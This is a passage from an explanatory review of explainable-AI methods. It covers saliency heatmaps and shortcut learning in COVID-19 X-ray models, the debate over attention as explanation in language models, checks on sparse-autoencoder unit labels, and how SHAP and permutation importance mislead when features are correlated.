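DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a fault with more serious consequences. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays mostly from scientific publications and 112,120 negative ones from one American hospital. The networks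 did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from another hospital system.

To find out why, the researchers used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that label the left or right side of the body (laterality markers).

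Several further checks supported this explanation:

- Simpler models had the same problem with new hospitals. So did the original networks when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.
- The researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. It changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed laterality markers.
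- They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one.
- They moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones. This multiplied the odds by about 700.

Almost any clumsy edit can disturb a network, so as a control the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. These results come from one pair of images, so they show that the markers could sway the network but not how often they did.

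DeGrave and colleagues add that testing at a new hospital may not reveal a fault if the spurious feature is there too. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex at both sets of hospitals, so a network could use any difference in infection rates between men and women without detecting signs of disease. A heatmap could then give reason to suspect a fault that the accuracy figures would not reveal.

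Other researchers have used heatmaps without testing them further. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that heatmaps highlighted the lower lungs and the edge of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. It describes these as possibly spurious features. That caution is appropriate, because confirming that they are spurious would require a test such as removing the wires.

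### Why heatmaps miss faults that nobody suspects

The researchers in these cases succeeded partly because the tag and the markers were small, visible and obviously irrelevant. A heatmap cannot show a feature absent from the images a person inspects. If a tag appears on a fifth of the horse pictures, someone who looks at ten random ones has an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If it appears on one in a hundred, someone who looks at a hundred still has a 37% chance of missing it.

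Even when the feature is in the picture, a reader has to recognise it as a problem. Highlighting on the bone looks normal in a hip X-ray, but Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may affect the whole image instead of leaving a mark in one corner. Someone who suspects the scanner can compare images from different machines, but someone who looks only at the heatmap may be reassured by the highlighted bone. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, calls heatmaps valuable for detecting bias, but it also reports an experiment in which they sometimes left people unable to tell whether a model had used a picture's content or its caption.

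Checking a suspected feature is simpler. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain it and computing the heatmap for the class it is supposed to predict. If the heatmap highlights the feature, editing it out of the images can test whether the model depends on it.

Software can reduce the reliance on luck by analysing many heatmaps at once. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps for each class and found four patterns among the horse pictures, two of which centred on the source tag. The analysis also revealed a fault in the neural network that had seemed sound. The network was recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

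Later methods extend the idea. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises scores over meaningful regions, and found that a model relied on a spurious feature that barely affected accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several spurious features at once, since each may occur in different places or in only some images. These methods make recurring patterns easier to notice, but a person still has to decide whether they are legitimate.

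### Where the model looked, but not what it used

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would leave out much of the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of a husky photograph whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same. The heatmaps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how the same pixels could support both labels.

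The limit arises because models that compute different things can receive the same attribution scores. Suppose a patch has two pixels, a and b, with values from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). One model computes a + b, so either bright pixel raises its output. Another computes 2ab, which stays at 0 unless both pixels are at least partly bright. When both pixels are 1, each model outputs 2, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a baseline of 0 give every pixel a score of 1, so the two heatmaps are identical. Setting b to 0 distinguishes the models, because the first then outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

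In real images, a bright patch on a dog's ear could mean that the network used the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. A highlighted lung in the COVID-19 study could reflect disease, or a difference in how two hospitals process their X-rays. *Cluster Paths* (2025) compared heatmaps for four photographs from a network that classified faces by hair. The heatmaps mostly covered the hair in the two photographs the network got right, and the eyes, nose and mouth in the two it got wrong. This is a clue to the mistakes, but it doesn't explain what about those faces misled the network.

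Editing the image can answer that question, as it did for the source tag. *RoentMod* (2025) uses a generative model to alter chest X-rays, so that researchers can look for spurious features by watching how a classifier responds to each change. It notes that earlier image generators sometimes invented details, and that radiologists had rarely checked the results. An edit identifies what the classifier used only if nothing else in the X-ray changed.

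## Heatmaps over words in language models

Text is convenient for testing heatmaps because researchers can delete one word from a sentence and leave the others unchanged, which is harder to do with part of an X-ray. The colours in a text heatmap can represent attention weights, attribution scores or the activations of one unit inside the model, and each needs its own checks.

### What the colours measure

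A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and a step called attention mixes information between tokens. For the token in position i, it computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and the attention weights αᵢⱼ are never negative and sum to 1. An attention heatmap colours token j by αᵢⱼ. The weight doesn't show what information vⱼ contains, or what later layers do with the mixture. In large models, each layer also runs several attention steps side by side, called heads, so a heatmap shows either one head or an average of many.

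An attribution heatmap shows how much each token contributed to an output, as scored by a method such as occlusion or Integrated Gradients. For a model that writes text, the output is usually the log-probability of a word or passage that the model produced. Each token enters the network as a vector. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes gradient times input as multiplying this vector by its gradient element by element. Software usually adds up the products to get one score per token.

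An activation heatmap colours each token by how strongly one unit responds there. Researchers look at the same unit over many passages to work out what it detects. As with images, the heatmap doesn't show whether the unit affected the output.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers often presented attention weights as explanations without testing them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such explanations on ten datasets, from film reviews to hospital discharge notes. Their main networks were recurrent, an older design that processes text one word at a time and carries information forward, with one attention step before the output.

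They first compared attention with gradients and with the change in output when they left out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. On full-length film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the average τ with gradients was only about 0.1. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both datasets, which suggests that the recurrent design was part of the problem. By the time attention weights a word's vector, the vector already contains information from other words, but the heatmap assigns all the weight to that one word.

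Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the output.

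Very different weights can produce the same output. Suppose the output depends on a weighted average of the evidence in three words' vectors, and the evidence is −4, −2 and 0. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give −2, and so do the weights 0.5, 0 and 0.5, although the two heatmaps have no highlighted word in common. The full-length film reviews averaged 179 tokens, so far more combinations of weights could give the same result.

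In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substituted weights. A network learns its attention together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, and nobody had shown that a trained network would produce them.

They also pointed out that some of the networks hardly needed attention. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Experiments that change the attention in such networks therefore prove little about attention in other networks.

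To find realistic alternatives, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new networks to imitate the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original's. This worked on all four remaining datasets. The F1 scores stayed about the same, while the average difference in attention exceeded 0.4 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The alternatives were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, but they came from trained networks.

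Last, they tested whether the weights were useful to a different model. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, with fixed weights on the words. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
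| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not show that the original network relied on those words. The alternative weights were also at a disadvantage, because training had pushed them away from the words that the original weights emphasised, which were often the useful ones.

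The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they use "explanation" in different senses. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for the output. If two incompatible heatmaps fit the same output, a reader can't conclude that either identifies those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, though not the only one, and that a plausible explanation can be useful even if others exist. They accepted that their own results should make anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers needed attention to be faithful when they already had attribution methods.

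### Attention in large language models

A further problem is that current language models often give extremely high attention to tokens that carry little information, such as the first token or a punctuation mark. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys this problem.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, explain why attention weights can be misleading. A token's effect on the attention output, which is a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, depends on its attention weight, the length of its value vector and whether that vector points the same way as the output. Suppose the first token has weight 0.8 and value −0.1, and the second has weight 0.2 and value 1. The output is −0.08 + 0.2 = 0.12. The second token contributes 167% of it and the first contributes −67%, although the first would be four times as bright in an attention heatmap.

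In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. With the first token excluded, they explained 45%, and combining them with the direction of the vectors raised this to 83%. Cunningham and Cirone also removed tokens' vectors from four language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. Raw attention was the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. Shrinking the first token's vector, which tends to oppose those of the other tokens, also made the predictions worse.

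Attention can also look nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model told not to use a certain word. The forbidden word in the instruction received on average 0.011 of the attention when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model complied. The words "do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

Attention can be a good guide to influence, but only after researchers calibrate it against deletions. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learned how much to rely on each head, because averaging over all heads gave poor results for some models, such as Phi-3.5-mini. They used 2,000 training examples and 32 random deletions of tokens from each. On new texts, the weighted attention predicted the effects of deletions about as well as a LIME-like method that needs many fresh deletions for every text. Using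 it to discard unimportant passages also improved the models' answers to questions.

### Testing the scores of individual words

Deletion is also the usual test of attribution heatmaps for text. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when researchers remove the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency measures how little it changes when they keep only those tokens. The two measures can favour different heatmaps. Suppose a filter flags any post that contains either of two slurs, and a post contains both. A heatmap that highlights only one slur scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because the other slur still triggers the filter.

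*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that some attribution methods for language models pick out a compact set of tokens that is enough to produce the output, while others spread their scores over broader evidence. The paper adjusts the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount of information, because a method could otherwise do better just by keeping more of the text.

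*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the words chosen by Integrated Gradients greatly lowered models' accuracy on hate speech, but the method often highlighted only a few toxic keywords. The paper treats this as a weakness because context also matters, but a faithful heatmap should highlight mainly keywords if the model reacts mainly to them.

Long answers raise another difficulty, because a model's conclusion depends on its own earlier sentences as well as on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through those sentences. In deletion tests with 500 examples on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this tracing beat the ordinary scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports a much smaller test of four measures on six models, with only seven prompts, which is too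 few to establish which measure is generally best.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithful scores as ones that predict the effects of specified interventions to within a stated tolerance. Gradients fall short of this standard because they measure the effects of tiny changes, and deleting a word is not a tiny change. Masking can also fall short because, like blurring part of a photograph, it produces inputs unlike the training data, unless the model saw masked text in training.

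### One unit with several apparent meanings

To find out what a unit detects, researchers commonly read the passages that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the passages that most activated one unit in BERT suggested different concepts on different datasets. Such a unit, or a combination of units, can seem to represent one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

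To see how the illusion arises, suppose a unit's activation is m + d, where m measures how much a sentence is about music and d measures how much it is about dates.

1. In a collection of song reviews, m ranges from 0 to 10 and d never exceeds 1. The ten strongest activations all come from sentences about music, so a reader labels the unit "music".
2. In a collection of history articles, the ranges are the other way round, and another reader labels the same unit "dates".
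3. Each label fits the ten sentences but not the unit. A sentence with m = 5 and d = 5 activates it as strongly as one with m = 10 and d = 0, and neither label predicts this.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to text collections, which cover only a small part of the sentences possible in English, and partly to the geometry of the vectors inside BERT. For example, if similar sentences have similar vectors, the sentences that lie furthest in almost any direction will tend to resemble one another, whether or not that direction represents a single concept.

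### Labels from sparse autoencoders

Much recent work applies the same procedure to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units "features", but they are not parts of the input, so "SAE units" is clearer.

An SAE often has 16,384 to 262,144 units, too many for people to label, so a language model reads passages that activate a unit and writes a label. The same model or another one then scores the label by using it to tell activating passages from others. The label can still be wrong. On Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such labels, the label for one unit from a related kind of network mentions factual statements and fact-checking. But the unit also responded to "factoextra", the name of a software package, and to "fact" followed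 by "ories", as in "factories", so it may detect the letters rather than the idea.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge the labels of a small sample of the 16,384 units in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, then used software to extend those judgements to the rest. Across the three experts, 45% to 51% of the units fell into the "well explained" category and 43% to 46% into "noisy", meaning that the passages had no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough, because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 units by hand and the software was much less accurate.

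A more direct comparison used 233 units that the experts had examined. A rule based only on automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy units as well explained. One of the researchers decided the correct answers with help from a language model, so they also involve judgement.

A label can also fit every passage shown and still be misleading. One SAE unit responded to "station", "static" and "Stanford", so a reader might conclude that it detects words beginning with "sta". But it didn't respond to "state", which had a separate unit. The experts discovered this only by comparing the two units.

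In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) units activate on new text similar to the passages that already activate them. For each unit, they gave a language model 15 activating passages, asked for ten new ones like them, and counted how many activated the unit. Of 1,347 units with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on no more than a fifth.

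In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples, so the quality of the passages did not explain the failures. Most of the units scored well, but the test had excluded about 79% of the original sample, including units that activated too rarely to supply 15 passages. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger sparse autoencoders.

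### Checks on a unit's label

The simplest check is to read passages from the whole range of activations. Kim and colleagues, for example, took five from each quarter of the range. The passages should also come from several collections, because any one may be narrow. For the music-and-dates unit, a mixed collection would contain both subjects at every level of activation. Random sets of passages are a useful control because they show how often a reader finds a pattern where there is none.

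Researchers can then test the label on new text that fits it and new text that doesn't. If the "fact" unit responds to "factory" but not to "that claim is true", the label is wrong. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study wanted to enter this kind of text because they couldn't answer some questions using the fixed examples.

These checks show what activates a unit but not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers switch the unit off or raise its activation (steering) and see whether the output changes in the way its label implies. Attribution scores are a poor substitute for these experiments. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for 116 SAE units with the effects of steering them. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly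 with its direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit can have a large effect even if its label is wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the units with the largest effects often reproduce one dominant component of the model's activations, and that training from a different random start often produces different units. Training a second SAE can show whether a unit appears again.

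Researchers also disagree about interventions that change a chosen direction in the activations instead of a single unit. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that these can also create illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it covers explanations that most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the method. The risk of an illusion is greater when software searches for a direction that produces the desired effect than when researchers choose the unit and predict the effect beforehand.

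## Bar charts under correlated features, different baselines and averaging

In a table of data, several columns often carry nearly the same information, and an importance bar chart has to divide the credit among them. The extreme case is a table that records one quantity twice, so that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row. Suppose that both average 0 and that both are 1 for a particular person. The three models

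f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2

then agree on every row, and each gives this person an output of 1. One version of SHAP scores the two features 1 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the third. Another version gives 0.5 and 0.5 for all three, so it credits x₂ in the first model although x₂ doesn't appear in the formula.

### Two versions of SHAP

Both versions use the Shapley formula, but they fill in missing features differently. Interventional SHAP, also known as marginal SHAP, draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values. If only x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ still averages 0, and so does the output of the model f = x₂. Conditional SHAP draws the missing values only from rows that match the known values, so x₂ must also be 1 and the average output rises to 1.

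Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional calculation, but their Kernel SHAP software approximates it with the interventional one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the right definition and that attempts to "improve" it are a mistake. In their view, a score should describe what happens to the output when someone changes an input. Entering a new value for x₁ doesn't change x₂, even if the two always vary together in the world, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. Under this definition, a feature that the model ignores always scores 0.

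One argument for conditional SHAP is that a model can use information about a feature without using the feature itself. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes and ignores race. Interventional SHAP gives race a score of exactly 0. Conditional SHAP can give it a nonzero score because race helps to predict the postcode, which may matter to an auditor looking for discrimination.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how all the features vary together, and its scores depend on which columns the user counts as features. For example, suppose A and B are independent signs, each present in half of all patients, and the output is 1 only if both are present. For a patient with both, A and B each score 0.375. If a column C that copies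 B is added, the paper's formulas give A 0.417 and B and C 0.167 each. A's bar is now 2.5 times as long as B's, although the outputs are the same for every patient.

The interventional version has the opposite weakness, because it runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. The table adds a fourth model to the example with two identical columns.

| Model | Output when both features are 1 | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
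|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1 | 3 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The last model also agrees with the others on all real data, yet its interventional scores make it look as if there are two strong, opposing effects. The scores describe the formula correctly, but its behaviour when x₁ and x₂ differ has never affected anyone. Kumar and colleagues add that people can exploit this. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally against real people but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the models look fair in the bar charts.

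A developer who wants to know which inputs affect the formula's output needs the interventional version, while someone looking for proxies needs the conditional one. Readers can't tell from the label "SHAP" which version they have. TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, originally estimated conditional averages, but Janzing and colleagues note that its developers later changed this.

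*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, based on what would happen if someone set a feature's value in the world. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 also sets x₂ to 1, but setting x₂ leaves x₁ at its average. The scores for f = x₂ are then 0.5 and 0.5, because x₁ acts through x₂, and those for f = x₁ are 1 and 0. This distinguishes direct from indirect influence, but the user has to know which feature causes the other, which neither the model nor the table shows.

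### Permutation importance and impossible rows

Permutation importance also creates unrealistic inputs, because shuffling one column breaks its correlation with the other columns. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model produce outputs for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so those outputs depend on how the model happens to extrapolate.

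They tested this on simulated data with a known correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, and x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a small neural network both ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Both models ranked the features correctly when all of them were independent. A linear model ranked them correctly in both cases, so the error occurred only when the features were correlated and the model was flexible.

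A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was a correlated feature with no effect. Nearly all the training points had both values high or both low, so the regions with one high and one low value were almost empty. For an input in those regions, each tree had to base its prediction on training points elsewhere, which it could select by splitting on either feature. The forest's output therefore varied with x₂ there, and shuffling x₂ moved many rows into those regions. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks on such data and found a different fault, which was that predictions varied from one network to the next much more in the empty regions than near the data.

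There are two main ways to keep the inputs realistic. One is to draw new values for a column that fit the other columns in the same row. The other is to remove or shuffle the column, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. These measures gave similar rankings in the simulations, but they make both x₁ and x₂ seem unimportant when the two are nearly the same, because a retrained model can use one in place of the other.

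Suppose a linear model has two normally distributed features, each with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and importance is the increase in average squared error. The formulas for linear models give each feature an importance of 2 under ordinary shuffling, but only 0.38 if the new values are drawn to be realistic given the other feature. Shuffling the two columns together, so that each pair of values stays intact, gives the pair an importance of 7.6. A reader couldn't work out the 7.6 from either set of single-feature bars. For correlated features, Hooker and Mentch consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle the pair jointly and then retrain.

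They also compared the measures on real data, using a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under the software's default permutation measure but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling. Temperature may still affect cycling, since other columns may carry the same information. But a developer who chose features from the default chart might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

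Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) support this criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They conclude that importance measures based on unrestricted shuffling are flawed because of extrapolation. They propose three replacements and show theoretically and numerically that these reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

### Why retraining can reorder the bars

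The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ fit the data equally well, so chance may decide which one training produces. Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about what this means for global rankings. It concerns three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
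- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores, which concerns their sum.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which j has the higher importance score and another in which k does. Under this assumption, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must put one of the two above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, but a ranking faithful to the second model must put k above j.

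The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, because no single ranking can match models that rank the features differently. Its practical importance depends on how often retrained models disagree, which Caraker and colleagues measure with a flip rate. The rate is 0% if the order of two features never changes and 50% if each order is equally likely.

They trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using XGBoost, which builds small decision trees one after another. Two measures of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Two other features had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important. Of the 435 pairs, 162 (37%) were unstable, with flip rates above 10%. Some of this instability came from the test data, which also changed from run to run. With the training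 and test sets fixed, 102 pairs (23%) were still unstable.

Neural networks were less stable than the tree models, with 380 of the 435 pairs (87%) above the 10% threshold. Kernel SHAP's estimates of Shapley values vary between runs, so the researchers ran it 20 times on one unchanged network to check whether this could explain the instability. Only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the trained networks.

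For people who receive a decision, the top bar can matter more than the full ranking. In a simulation with five correlated income features, the main reason given for rejection varied across 25 models for 43.2% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 52 of them (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate over 10%. They describe this as the "most important feature" changing, but they counted flips anywhere in the ranking. They call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But chance can also raise the figure. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being measured above 10%. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would exceed 10% about 90% of the time.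 This may partly explain why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features counted as unstable, compared with 35% of smaller ones.

### When the ranking theorem applies

Caraker and colleagues argue that the theorem's assumption inevitably holds, but their argument applies only when features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable. In a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. None of the three correlated pairs in that dataset was unstable.

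When two features are highly correlated, it is unclear how much their importance must differ for their order to be stable. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, the flips disappeared once the features' effects differed by 0.2, for example 1.1 and 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference, the flip rate was 48% in one of the paper's experiments and 0% in another.

The instability also requires some variation in training. When XGBoost ran without random sampling, all 50 models gave identical rankings. The rankings became unstable again when each model saw a different 80% of the training rows, as might happen when a company updates its data. The instability also depends on the version of SHAP. The conditional version ties exact duplicates in every model, but the paper proves that its rankings can still flip when similar features are not exact copies.

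The theorem does not invalidate a ranking for one particular model. If a bank uses a single model, the faithful ranking for that model is the relevant one for its customers, even if retraining would change it. But that ranking is not a fact about the data, and it may not hold after the next update.

### Disagreement between methods

Switching to another attribution method can also change the bars, even when the model stays the same. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one for the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs. They didn't mind if the scores differed in size, since the methods use different scales.

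The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the 11 highest-scoring words at the same rank. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same super-pixels, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

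Agreement can also look better than it is when there are few features. One of the datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features. Any two lists of the top five share at least three features, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average.

On COMPAS, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected, because only the first pair measures plain slopes. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods correctly measure different things, but this can't explain all of it.

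Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a bar, even with the same method. Suppose a loan model adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income and an applicant earns $50,000. Income scores +20 against a baseline of $40,000, the average for all applicants, but −20 against a baseline of $60,000, the average for approved applicants. A rejected applicant would probably find the second bar more useful.

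Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting bar charts for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When a disagreement involved Kernel SHAP, they chose it 66.7% of the time. Its popularity is weak evidence that it suited the question, especially since the task gave people no particular question to answer.

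*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. Users may benefit if the resulting model really is simpler. But agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can give identical scores and both fail to show what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail in this way.

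### What an average leaves out

Most global charts average absolute scores, which can hide a feature that matters a lot for only a few people. If a feature scores 2.0 for 5% of people and 0 for everyone else, its average is 0.1. It ranks below a feature that scores 0.15 for everyone, even though the first feature may decide the outcome for that 5%.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, looked for such effects in two real datasets. Adult contains records from the 1994 US census, and their model predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. NHANES is a health survey, and their model predicted a person's risk of death. They ranked the features by the average absolute SHAP score and by three other statistics:

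- The range is the highest score minus the lowest.
- The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, which leaves out extreme cases.
- The top-three frequency is the share of people for whom the feature is among the three with the largest absolute scores.

In the Adult data, capital gains (profits from selling assets) had the third-highest average importance, 0.73, but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours averaged 0.43 but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average importance but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. In NHANES, red and white blood cell counts both had large ranges, but only the white count also had a large typical range. The white count therefore mattered for a sizeable group, while the red count may have mattered only for a few outliers.

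None of these statistics is enough alone. The range can depend on a single person, and the typical range can miss a group that makes up less than 5% of the data. If a feature scores 0.15 for everyone, both ranges are 0. The statistics also don't show who the affected people are. To find out whether a model treats older patients differently, for example, a developer has to make separate charts for older and younger patients or plot the individual scores.

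Okeson and colleagues showed the four charts to seven developers who had first seen only the usual one. As intended, the developers became less certain that they understood the model. Several used differences between the rankings to decide what to investigate. One of them noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is so low that it probably reflects missing or mistyped data. But the developers worried that comparing four charts would take too long in ordinary work.

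### Why a long bar is not evidence of a cause

Suppose a model predicts whether people have diabetes partly from whether they take insulin. Insulin will probably have a long bar, because the model's output depends heavily on it. But doctors prescribe insulin because patients have diabetes, and it doesn't cause the disease. Changing the entry from "yes" to "no" would lower the predicted risk, but a patient who actually stopped taking insulin could die.

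Janzing and colleagues defend interventional SHAP in causal language, but the causes they mean are the model's inputs and the effect is its output. They note that in the real world, the predicted quantity may itself cause the features.

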